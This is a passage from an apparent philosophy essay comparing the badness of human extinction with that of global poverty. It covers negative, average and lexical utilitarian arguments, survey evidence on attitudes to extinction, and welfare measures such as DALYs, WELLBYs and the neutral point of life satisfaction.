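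A strict person-affecting theorist can avoid this by counting only Anna, who is better off alive. But the theorist's rankings of Afryea's three outcomes are then circular, because she must also say that Afryea alone is better than the equal pair. Frick has since proposed that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which other options are available. Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and that it would be odd if their ranking changed when someone did choose them.

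### Benatar's argument

Benatar thinks that coming into existence harms everyone, even people with happy lives, so his argument doesn't rely on the chance that a few future people will be miserable. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone who exists.

Mogensen tests this on a life with two periods, a blissful one with welfare 5 and a mildly unpleasant one with welfare -1. Benatar thinks that, compared with never existing, the unpleasant period is a disadvantage and the blissful one is no advantage, so he concludes that the life as a whole is worse than never existing. This again assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad overall.

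Benatar's own view gives him a reason to doubt this assumption. He accepts that a life with some pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Mogensen compares such a life, with welfare of 1 in both periods, to the life with welfare of 5 and then -1. Most people would choose the second life, because the bliss more than makes up for the mild pain. If the second life is better than one that is no worse than never existing, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to treat most visits to the dentist as irrational, because he would have to deny that it is ever better for someone to accept pain now for greater happiness later.

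Mogensen grants Benatar's premises about absent pleasures and pains for the sake of argument. He shows that they don't justify extinction on their own.

### Average welfare in a crowded universe

Average utilitarianism seems to give good reason to prioritize reducing poverty over preventing extinction. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare 1. We can raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create any number of new people at 1.5. Total utilitarians prefer the second option if it creates more than about 6.7 billion new people. Average utilitarians always prefer the first, because it raises the average to 2, while the second leaves the average below 1.5 however many people it adds.

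But the calculation leaves out everyone whom the choice doesn't affect: people who have already died, animals, and perhaps creatures on other planets. Tarsney and Thomas call them the background population. They prove that as this population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank outcomes in the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, with *c* set at the average welfare of the background. For two outcomes X and Y, where X has the higher critical-level value V, average utilitarians will agree that X is better if the size of the background Z satisfies

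|Z| > ( |X| · V(Y) − |Y| · V(X) ) ÷ ( V(X) − V(Y) )

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of individuals in each outcome, leaving out the background.

In Anna's case, let X be continuing and Y ending, and let the background be animals whose lives average zero. The threshold is (4 × 40 − 1 × 70) ÷ (70 − 40) = 3, so four such animals are enough to make continuing better. With four, the average is 40 ÷ 5 = 8 if humanity ends and 70 ÷ 8 = 8.75 if it continues. If the background were instead very many happy people averaging 20, ending would still be better, because Anna's descendants would bring the average down.

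Animals therefore matter because they make the background population enormous and determine its average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals were alive at any recent time, whereas only around a hundred billion humans have ever lived. Most animals have short lives and probably narrower welfare ranges than ours, so their lifetime welfare is likely to be close to zero on a human scale. An average utilitarian who counts them all will treat nearly every decent human life as an improvement, while one who counts only humans will think that future lives must be better than the human average so far.

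If most wild animals have lives that are bad on balance, the critical level is negative. Mogensen points out that average utilitarians could then welcome human survival even if future human lives were, on average, not worth living, as long as they were less bad than those of the background population. This parallels Parfit's case of the tyrants, with wild animals in place of the victims, and few people would want to defend human survival on those grounds.

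The result also depends on scale, because average utilitarians value each extra life about equally only while the added population is small compared with the background population. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ human lives would be a small addition to all the insects that have ever lived, but 10⁵² simulated lives would far outnumber them, and beyond that point more lives would hardly change the average. To value all 10⁵² lives about equally, an average utilitarian would have to assume that the universe contains a vast amount of life elsewhere.

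Tarsney and Thomas extend their result to theories that behave like total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones, and to several egalitarian theories, though one egalitarian formula they examine never becomes additive. They also defend counting the background against the objections that we should ignore it when making decisions and that animals should count for less when we measure its size. Even if they are right, their theorem implies only that average utilitarians should agree with a critical-level theory, and whether that theory favours survival depends on how good future lives would be.

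### Reasons to survive that are not sums of welfare

Some philosophers think humanity should go on even if extra happy lives add no value. G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Frick applies this idea to humanity, which he thinks is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This would explain why so many people want humanity to last but see no need to fill the Earth with as many people as it can hold. It would also explain what is wrong with replacing everyone with digital minds that have the same total welfare.

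Mogensen has several doubts. If good lives are greedily neutral, they can cancel the value of preserving humanity just as they cancelled Afryea's gain. Cohen also wanted to conserve only things that are valuable on the whole, and he refused to extend the bias to unjust institutions that have some good in them. If the human future contained so much suffering that total utilitarians preferred extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans have also been driving other vertebrates extinct for 500 years at rates at least as high as those of past mass extinctions, and anyone who values species for themselves has to weigh that against the value of preserving ours.

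Samuel Scheffler offers a reason to prolong our species that concerns people already alive. He thinks much of what we do matters to us only because we expect others to carry on valuing similar things after we die. A cancer researcher or a composer would have less reason to work if nobody were going to live after them. James Lenman compares our dismay at imminent extinction to the feelings of people who had planned to have children and learn that they can't. Handfield thinks this is the most powerful kind of reason to prolong our species. Since the universe will not support life forever, some generation must be the last and bear this loss, but postponing extinction always helps the generation that would otherwise have been last.

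If extinction is painless and comes without warning, however, nobody finds out that their projects have failed. Scheffler's reason then counts only if unfinished work can make a person's life go worse without her knowing it, which a hedonist has to deny. A hedonist can count the comfort people now take in expecting a future, but the extinction itself does not reduce that comfort.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit mentioned another value, the highest achievements in science and art, which he expected to come in future centuries. Mogensen doubts that we should simply add achievements up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola might have had a greater career as a film-maker if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now* and made wine. If a falling average can make a career less great, it might do the same to the history of a species, and people who value great achievements might prefer a shorter history.

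### What the public thinks

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with him. They dropped the reference to nuclear war, replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and lowered the share killed in the lesser catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions and asked them to rank the three outcomes. In each version, between 78% and 90% ranked no catastrophe best and complete extinction worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted extinction as "uniquely bad" for those who chose the second. They repeated the study with 855 Americans.

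| Version | UK, extinction uniquely bad | US, extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

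Parfit's prediction was correct. The researchers think people focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. The zebra version fits this explanation, since most people feel less for zebras than for humans. The sterilisation version, which is closest to Sidgwick's case, supports it only in the British sample. In the American sample, its difference from the basic version could have been due to chance.

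The utopia version is harder to interpret. It describes a far better future, but it also states that humanity recovers, which the basic version doesn't mention. In the basic version, someone who doubts that 20% of humanity could rebuild has good reason to call the first step bigger, even if she cares about the future as much as Parfit did. The utopia version's description of extinction also mentions the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been moved by that loss rather than by future happiness.

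Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% did in the utopia version. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, and 86% of those given the basic version agreed with Parfit without prompting. Prioritising existential risk and sharing Parfit's judgement evidently go together, though these results can't show which comes first.

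In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked samples in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% said it would, compared with 78% of Americans in an earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues. American participants thought painful extinction was worse than painless extinction but tended to consider both bad. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons they endorsed most strongly, and neither reason depends on anyone suffering.

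When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, they put reducing poverty well ahead of reducing the risk of extinction. Improving healthcare came first with an average rank of 2.63, reducing poverty second at 2.84, and reducing the risk of extinction sixth at 5.32. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, and told them to use this method when they answered. Those participants gave extinction no higher priority, relative to issues such as healthcare and education, than participants who hadn't been taught the method.

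## Views on which happiness cannot simply offset suffering

Total utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, so on their view enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Karl Popper rejected this view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, and *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (Ord, 2013) quotes his remarks at length. Popper saw "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". He thought a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also objected to treating pain as a negative quantity of pleasure, which a single welfare scale has to do. He wanted to replace the goal of the greatest happiness with that of the least avoidable suffering for all.

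Mogensen turns these remarks into a theory by splitting welfare into a good part, well-being, and a bad part, ill-being. On negative utilitarianism, outcome *x* is worse than outcome *y* if

Σ nᵢ(x) > Σ nⱼ(y)

where nᵢ(x) is the ill-being in the whole life of individual *i*. Happiness doesn't appear in the formula, though Popper's words also fit a version in which it breaks ties.

People now alive have about 332 billion years left between them. Suppose their average welfare level of 0.6 consists of 0.7 pleasure minus 0.1 suffering (an invented split). Painless extinction would then remove 232 billion units of pleasure and 33 billion units of suffering. A total utilitarian would count this as a net loss of 199 billion, while a negative utilitarian who considers only these people would count it as a gain of 33 billion.

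Popper probably didn't hold this theory. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), thought a charitable reader would not attribute it to Popper, and Mogensen reports that Popper later disowned the interpretation. Mogensen adds that few philosophers today take the theory seriously, though the Center for Reducing Suffering, which defends such views, lists several academics who have endorsed it or a similar one.

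### Smart's weapon

Ninian Smart, J. J. C. Smart's brother, invented the painless weapon to show what was wrong with Popper's principle. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler who controls the weapon and has to decide whether to use it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should bring about whichever outcome contains the least suffering.
2. If everyone lives on, there will be some suffering before they all die naturally.
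3. The weapon kills everyone at once and causes no suffering.
4. So there will be less suffering if the ruler uses the weapon.
5. So he should use it.
6. But using it would be wicked, so the principle in step 1 is false.

Smart thought the killing needn't even be painless. Toothache and illness would cause most people far more suffering over the rest of their lives than the brief pain of a stabbing, so on Popper's principle a murderer would usually benefit his victim.

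Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and allow no tyranny, and the ruler presumably breaks both principles. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because of the misery it causes in the long run, and that using the weapon would leave no one to suffer that misery.

Mogensen, crediting Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), points out that step 4 doesn't follow from steps 2 and 3, because the weapon leaves other animals alive. If people disappeared, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which starve, fall ill or die soon after birth. If their extra suffering exceeded the 33 billion units that humans would be spared plus the suffering that farmed animals would be spared, the ruler would have made things worse by Popper's standard. Knutsson adds that if people survived, they might one day learn to reduce the suffering of wild animals, which nobody else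 is likely to do.

The argument can be repaired by supposing that the weapon kills every creature that can suffer. Smart nearly said this when he called its user the saviour of mankind "and for that matter of the animals too". Even then, such creatures might evolve again, so the weapon would also have to keep the planet lifeless. The repaired argument concerns the end of all sentient life, so a negative utilitarian can accept its conclusion and still think that human extinction alone would be bad.

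That conclusion is hard to accept. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better to painlessly end a paradise if the only suffering in its entire future would be one person's mild headache. Ajantaival (2022), who defends a family of views of this kind, accepts the implication. He asks whether we would create the same paradise where nothing had existed before. If we wouldn't, our reluctance to end it may be just attachment to the status quo. But on the deprivation account the two choices differ, because ending the paradise deprives existing people of their futures, while not creating it deprives no one. Ajantaival's comparison will therefore persuade only those who already disregard that loss.

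### Killing everyone to replace them

Knutsson's main reply to Smart is that total utilitarians face a similar case. Total utilitarianism ranks replacement by digital minds equal to survival if total welfare is the same. If the replacements would have slightly more welfare, the theory implies that it would be right to painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth to make way for them, even if Earth were already a paradise with no suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this problem. Knutsson complains that academics have barely mentioned the problem since, while they still cite Smart.

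The two theories are closely parallel on the killing itself, because neither gives independent weight to the victims' consent. A total utilitarian might reply that her theory at least recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that this means little until someone explains how to count situations. There are also situations where total utilitarianism requires the killing and negative utilitarianism forbids it, such as when the replacements would have far more happiness but also somewhat more suffering.

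Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent harm is easier to justify than killing to create happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. These examples make negative utilitarianism look milder than it is. The animal is in pain that nobody can relieve and the attacker is a threat, but many of the people Smart's weapon would kill enjoy their lives, and some would be killed to spare them a few illnesses.

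The parallel fails because the replacement leaves a world full of happy beings, while the repaired version of Smart's weapon leaves a dead planet. Someone who objects to the loss of all that happiness will object just as much if nobody is killed and everyone stops having children. Knutsson sets this objection aside to concentrate on killing, so his reply doesn't answer it.

Knutsson's separate answer is that there is no positive well-being to lose. When he examines the best moments of his own life, he finds relief and sometimes excitement about what comes next, but nothing he would call better than neutral. If everyone were like this, welfare levels would run from -1 to 0 and extinction couldn't take away anything good. Many people would describe their experiences differently. Knutsson doesn't insist that they are mistaken about what they feel. He thinks the disagreement comes down to how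 we choose to label experiences, and he is unsure what more anyone can say about that.

Critics have conceded part of his case. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson granted in 2022 that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to its rival, and he looked for new ones that don't. The reply denies that he found any.

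Replacement is more plausible if artificial intelligence causes the extinction. Knutsson points out that an AI system that killed everyone might expand beyond the Earth in search of resources and create enormous numbers of sentient beings. Negative utilitarians therefore have more reason to fear this kind of extinction than most others.

### An hour of agony

A more moderate position is that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for the very worst. This is a lexical view, meaning that some goods or evils outweigh any amount of lesser ones. *Would extinction be so bad?* (Crisp, 2021) argues that the view is reasonable, using a case in which an asteroid will suddenly end all life on Earth unless you deflect it.

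Crisp borrows a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who thought that to judge an outcome we should imagine going through all the experiences in it. If God offered Crisp every pleasure and pain that will ever occur if the asteroid misses, he says he wouldn't be eager to accept. Because such huge totals are hard to think about, he reduces the suffering to an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as long a period of pleasure as you like, and compares this with immediate extinction. He thinks it isn't unreasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure could make up for the hour. If it can't, a future that contains even one such hour is worse than no future, and the best outcome is for the asteroid to hit.

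In *Pessimism about the Future*, a longer academic paper, Crisp supports this with two comparisons. Some people think that reading a Jane Austen novel is worth more than any number of cold lemonades on hot days, and some think a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore hangnail. If one pleasure can outweigh any amount of another, and one pain any amount of another, he sees no reason to rule out a pain that outweighs any amount of pleasure. He claims only that this view is as reasonable as its denial. In both pieces he says that he isn't arguing that extinction would be good.

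Crisp worries that people who have never been tortured can't judge how bad it is, and that even those who have may forget. He quotes Harriet Martineau, a Victorian writer with an excruciatingly painful uterine tumour, who found that between attacks she could remember that she had been in pain but not what it was like. The colonoscopy studies also suggest that memory is a poor guide to pain. But someone in agony is badly placed to appreciate the pleasures being weighed against it, so the unreliability of memory doesn't settle whether to trust judgements made during the pain or those made afterwards.

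Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, would give total priority to preventing suffering that the person enduring it judges impossible to outweigh. He describes Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973 and treated against his will for ten months while he asked to die. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and considered his life happy, but still held that no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through. Vinding recognises that someone in ecstasy might judge her pleasure great enough to outweigh any pain, and the two judgments can't both be right. He sides with the sufferer out of sympathy for whoever is worst off, which is a moral choice that the testimony alone doesn't require.

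The standard objection to all such views uses a sequence of pains, each slightly milder than the last. Suppose that an hour of any pain in the sequence is less bad than a hundred hours of the next, and that fifty such steps lead from electric-shock torture to a sore hangnail. An hour of torture is then less bad than 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, hours of hangnail pain. If one pleasant day makes up for an hour of hangnail pain, 10¹⁰⁰ pleasant days make up for all of it, and therefore for the torture. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the lexical view has to say that somewhere in the sequence, an hour of one pain is worse than any number of hours of the next, even though the two feel almost the same.

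Vinding accepts that even a split second of suffering that the victim judges impossible to outweigh is worse than any duration of intense suffering just below that threshold. He adds that in real life anyone who suffered that intensely for long would almost certainly reach the threshold.

Crisp replies that agony is a distinct quality, which hangnail pain lacks and which appears somewhere in the sequence of pains. We needn't know where, just as we can tell that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs make the difference. This shows that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is unclear. But very little depends on whether we call a borderline man bald, so the comparison doesn't explain why a trivial increase in voltage, wherever it comes, should make the difference between a pain that a finite amount of happiness can offset and one that no amount can.

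Crisp also considers splitting the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across an immensely long and happy life. Choosing death over the occasional terrible second looks like a mistake. Crisp says we may fail to grasp how bad all those seconds are together. He also suggests that much of the horror of torture lies in dread, humiliation and despair, which we can appreciate only by imagining a longer stretch of it. The second explanation is more convincing, but it makes the length of the torture crucial, and Crisp admits that he simply stipulates an hour.

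Crisp's asteroid kills animals as well as people, whereas painless human extinction would end torture but not predation. Vinding counts being eaten alive, sometimes over hours, among the most common forms of extreme suffering. It is therefore unclear whether a lexical view about agony favors human extinction until we know how much agony animals would suffer with and without us.

### Excellent lives and mildly bad ones

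Lexical views can also favour survival. Mogensen describes one, which he calls lexical total utilitarianism, in which a life's welfare is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*). The first measures something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures", such as enjoying great art, and the second measures lower ones, such as eating peanuts. Each number is added up separately across everyone. The outcome with the larger total of *a* is better, and *b* matters only if the totals of *a* are equal. This view avoids the repugnant conclusion, because no number of lives at (0, 1) can outweigh one life at (100, 0).

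It also conflicts with what he calls the negative balancing principle, which is roughly that however many good lives we add to the world, the addition as a whole is undesirable if it also includes enough bad lives, even slightly bad ones. Ordinary total utilitarians accept this principle because enough small negative amounts can outweigh any positive sum.

Mogensen's example is the broiler, a chicken raised for meat. American farms produced nearly nine billion of them in 2007. Using invented values, one excellent human life might be (1, 20) and each broiler's life (0, -0.1). One such human life and nine billion broiler lives add up to (1, -899,999,980). An empty world is (0, 0), so the world with one flourishing person and nine billion unhappy chickens is better because its first number is higher. It would still be better with nine trillion chickens.

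This works only if the chickens' misery never lowers the first number, *a*. If each broiler were at -0.000001 on *a*, nine billion of them would total -9,000, and it would take more than 9,000 excellent lives to outweigh them. Suffering that is mild on average isn't enough either, because the total would be the same if one bird in a million suffered badly enough to count as -1 on *a* and the rest were at zero.

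Writers disagree about whether broilers' lives are only mildly bad. Mogensen cites the agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who noted that the birds have ample food and water, that about 5% die before slaughter, and that their lives are short and dull but not, on the whole, full of suffering. Another writer he cites calls broilers' lives the most wretched of any farm animal's. Knutsson reports that, on a scale from -10 to 10, Norwood rated broilers' lifetime welfare at 3 and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields rated it at -8. Norwood rated caged laying hens at -8 and Shields rated them at -7, so even if Norwood is right about broilers, Mogensen's defence may not extend to hens.

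Better measurements of the birds' pain would narrow this disagreement but wouldn't settle which of the two numbers the pain belongs to. The same problem arises for humans. If an hour of torture is as bad as Crisp suggests, it presumably counts against the first number, and the human future will contain many such hours as well as many excellent lives. We would then have to weigh the torture against the excellent lives, which the lexical view was supposed to make unnecessary. The lexical view also faces the objection from small steps, because a sequence of slightly less impressive pleasures leads from reading Jane Austen down to drinking lemonade.

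### Should anyone act on these views?

Writers who give priority to preventing suffering have mostly argued against causing or hastening extinction. Ajantaival separates the question of which imaginary world is better from what anyone should do in the real one, and gives several reasons why his views don't support trying to empty the world.

One is cooperation. Nearly everyone wants less suffering, and people who seemed willing to kill for that aim would lose all their allies. In Ajantaival's view, they also have little to gain. For someone concerned with suffering, a future where people take suffering seriously is not much worse than no future, while a future that goes terribly wrong could be far worse than either. It therefore makes sense to work with others to avoid such a future.

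A related reason is backlash. The Irish Times' *Ideas in philosophy on human extinction are toxic seeds* attacked Crisp's article by name, even though the article included a disclaimer. Any violent attempt would discredit concern for suffering far more thoroughly.

An attempt to cause extinction could also make suffering worse. It would probably fail and leave the world more ruthless. If it wiped out only humans, wild animals might multiply, or another intelligent species might evolve and spread through space with less concern for suffering than we have. Ajantaival argues that a civilisation able and willing to end all suffering on Earth could do more by surviving to prevent it elsewhere. He recommends treating non-violence as absolute in practice, because he thinks eroding it raises the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

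A morally uncertain person might be 80% confident in negative utilitarianism and 20% confident in total utilitarianism. On the invented figures for people now alive, she expects extinction to bring a gain of 0.8 × 33 = about 26 billion and a loss of 0.2 × 199 = about 40 billion, so she should oppose it unless her confidence in negative utilitarianism rises above roughly 86%. The calculation assumes that a unit of suffering counts equally on both theories, and it fails for lexical views. If no amount of happiness can outweigh an hour of agony, even a small credence in that view outweighs all other considerations. But a small credence in lexical total utilitarianism has the same effect in the opposite direction, so the calculation gives no answer.

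A sceptic may suspect that these reasons were chosen because they agree so well with what everyone else already believes. Cooperation and backlash matter only if people are still around afterwards, so they count against a failed attempt but not against Smart's weapon. The chance of a worse outcome is a consideration on both sides, because a surviving humanity might carry animal farming to other planets or create suffering minds in huge numbers. Knutsson himself denies that good habits and firm rules settle the matter in theory. A utilitarian of either kind who cultivates a horror of killing must still say that killing everyone would be right if it had the best consequences.

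In practice, though, the reasons against trying to end humanity are sufficient, and a negative utilitarian can consistently refuse to take part. Nobody has Smart's weapon or could know that using it would reduce suffering, and any real attempt would be violent, likely to fail and impossible to undo if it succeeded.

A negative utilitarian can accept all these arguments against hastening extinction and still see little reason to fund work that only makes human survival more likely. Ajantaival would rather improve the lives of any beings who exist in the future, above all by making the worst futures less likely.

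## How human poverty is placed on the scale

Placing poverty on the scale starts with counting the people who are poor now. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live in extreme poverty in 2026, which the Bank defines as living on less than $3.00 a day. That is one person in ten, the same share as in 2019. The familiar figure of about 700 million dates from before 2025, when the Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3.00. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) associates living below the line with going without basics such as food and shelter. Another 2.9 billion people live on between $3.00 and $8.30 a day.

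Poverty also kills. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) estimates that about 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, nearly half of them newborns. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 58% of these deaths and Southern Asia for 25%. Cheap, proven treatments could have prevented most of the deaths. Unlike the deaths in painless extinction, these are often painful and leave parents grieving.

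### Counting lost health

Researchers calculate DALYs by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighting each year of illness by its severity. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies 30 years early adds 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 (uncertainty range 2.57 to 3.08 billion), or about a third of a healthy year for every person alive.

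This total does not measure poverty, because 1.80 billion of it comes from heart disease, strokes, diabetes and other non-communicable conditions, which also kill many rich people. Infections, malnutrition and deaths around birth, which are closer to what people mean by diseases of poverty, account for 681 million.

DALYs also miss much of what is bad about being poor. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, notes that they leave out gains in income. A healthy family that can't afford a decent roof adds nothing to the total. DALYs leave out happiness too. A healthy year counts the same whether or not the person enjoys it, and a child's death adds the same number of lost years whatever her life would have been like.

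### Asking people about their lives

Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their lives as a whole. In the best-known version, interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and to say which step they are on. Economists use such answers to calculate WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year, so raising someone from 3 to 5 for four years is worth eight WELLBYs.

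Adding WELLBYs across people assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, tested this in a pilot survey of 128 people in Britain. When researchers asked what a 10 meant, 34% chose the most satisfied any human could possibly be, and 42% the most satisfied they personally could become. A Kenyan farmer who gives the second answer may mean a much lower level of satisfaction by 10 than a Londoner who gives the first. The wording of the question matters too. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) finds that countries rank in a different order when people are asked about the ladder than when they are asked directly about satisfaction.

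A hedonist's more basic complaint is that people can judge their lives to be going badly and still feel cheerful for most of the day. In experience sampling, the method closest to hedonism, researchers ask people at random moments how they feel. Averaging many such reports avoids the memory errors seen in the colonoscopy studies. But people rarely answer a prompt during childbirth or a malarial fever, so the method can miss the worst moments. It also leaves out the years a dead child would have had.

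Large international surveys come closest to this when they ask which emotions people felt the day before. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that positive emotions are about twice as frequent as negative ones worldwide. This is mildly encouraging, but it describes the whole world rather than the poorest tenth. It also leaves out how intense the emotions were, and one hour of severe pain could outweigh several pleasant hours.

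### Where the neutral point lies

To turn a ladder score into welfare, we need to know which step is neutral. Dupret and Plant (2026) collected the existing estimates in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, converting several from scales of 0 to 100.

| What researchers asked about | Sample | Average answer (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
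| The point at which life stops being worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life against quality | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level above which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Being as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
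| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average of 2.82 combines answers to different questions. The Happier Lives Institute's pilot asked the same people two of these questions and got very different answers. 70% chose 5 as the point where they would be just as satisfied as dissatisfied, while nearly half chose 0 as the point where life would stop being worth living for them, leaving aside its effects on others. Many people therefore think that a life they were thoroughly dissatisfied with would still be worth living.

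People who put the neutral point low may be thinking of pleasures they would still have. They may also have imagined a bad patch rather than a whole life at that level, or felt that it was wrong to call any life worthless. A hedonist can accept only the first as a reason to put the neutral point low. If welfare is happiness, a life is worth continuing when it is happy on balance, whatever the person thinks about it. Dupret and Plant conclude that a hedonist should put the neutral point on a happiness scale at 5, if 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. But the ladder doesn't measure happiness, and they suggest that people at 2 for life satisfaction might be at about 5 for happiness.

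The lowest estimate comes from IDinsight's 2019 survey of 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya, described in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. Respondents put themselves at 2.8 on the ladder on average, far below the national averages of roughly 4.5 to 5.5, because IDinsight sought out poor people.

If the top of the ladder is the top of the human range and *N* is the neutral point, a score of *s* converts to a welfare level of

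(*s* − *N*) ÷ (10 − *N*)

The average respondent, who scores 2.8, is at 0.24 on the welfare scale if *N* is 0.56, at 0.1 if *N* is 2, and at -0.44 if *N* is 5. If *N* is 2.82, the average estimate, she is almost exactly at zero.

This evidence doesn't support calling lives in extreme poverty bad on balance. The two estimates that put the average respondent well below zero come from asking about the balance of satisfaction and about a minimum acceptable standard, and neither is the same as asking whether life is worth having. Respondents also described the ladder's steps mostly in terms of money and possessions, and much less in terms of health, so someone who puts herself at 2 may be accurately reporting that she is poor, rather than that she is miserable.

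The evidence doesn't show that these lives are good either. Seventy people is a tiny sample, and people may cling to life even when they are unhappy. An average of 2.8 also includes many people at 0 or 1. In Afghanistan, which has the lowest average score in the world, two thirds of respondents answered 0 or 1, according to RNA News' *Afghans report the lowest life satisfaction in the world*. All of them would be below a neutral point of 2, but only those who answered 0 would be below a neutral point of 0.56. Quite possibly, the average life in extreme poverty is worth living but tens of millions of such lives aren't.

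### A shortfall is not a negative total

A life can be much worse than it should be and still be good for the person living it. A poor farmer might be at +2, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 10 is the top of the human range. If she weren't poor, she would be at +6. Poverty lowers her welfare by 4 points a year, while death would deprive her of only the 2 points a year she has now.

Over 40 years of poverty, she loses 40 × 0.4 = 16 full-welfare years compared with the life she could have had. Dying at the start of those years would deprive her of 40 × 0.2 = 8. If she would have escaped poverty after ten years, however, dying would deprive her of 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.6 = 20, while she would lose only 10 × 0.4 = 4 to poverty. If her welfare were negative instead, at -2, she would lose 8 points a year to poverty, and an early death would spare her 2 points for each year she would have stayed at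 that level.

Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, estimated how large the shortfall is. They asked 20,000 people in seven countries, from Nigeria and India to the United States, to imagine a drug that would lengthen their lives but cost so much that their households would be poor from then on. From the answers, they estimated θ, the fraction of a year's welfare that a person loses by being poor:

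θ = (welfare when not poor − welfare when poor) ÷ (welfare when not poor − welfare when dead)

The paper's main estimate of θ is 0.75, so losing a year of life is as bad as 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 years of poverty. The farmer's θ is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, which is within the paper's plausible range of 0.5 to 1. Most respondents imagined poverty by their own country's standards, and people who have never been that poor may misjudge what it is like. The model assumes that being poor is never worse than being dead, so the result can't be used to show that poor people's lives are worth living.

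If we apply the farmer's figures, which nobody has measured, to all 811 million people in extreme poverty, the shortfall is 811 million × 0.4 = 324 million full-welfare years annually. The deaths of 4.9 million children each year would add 59 million if each child lost 60 years at level 0.2, or 176 million if those years would have been at 0.6. The combined loss from poverty and child mortality would be about 380 to 500 million full-welfare years annually. This total depends heavily on where the poverty line is set. Including the 2.9 billion people who live on between $3.00 and $8.30 a day would add another 580 million if each falls short by 0.2.

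Painless extinction would end the 324 million shortfall by killing the people who fall short, without raising any farmer to +6. Those people would lose the welfare they do have, which is 811 million × 0.2 = 162 million full-welfare years annually, and more if some of them would have escaped poverty.

A measure that records only burdens counts a poor person's death as an improvement. The number of people in poverty, for example, falls whenever a poor person dies, and would fall to zero if everyone died. Economists call this the mortality paradox. Decerf and colleagues avoid it by adding lost years of life to years in poverty, and by counting each lost year as at least as bad as a year in poverty. For the farmer, each lost year counts as 1.5 years of poverty. Her death removes one year of poverty from the total and adds 1.5, so the burden rises by half a year of poverty. On the welfare scale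 that is half of 4, or 2, the same amount she loses by dying.

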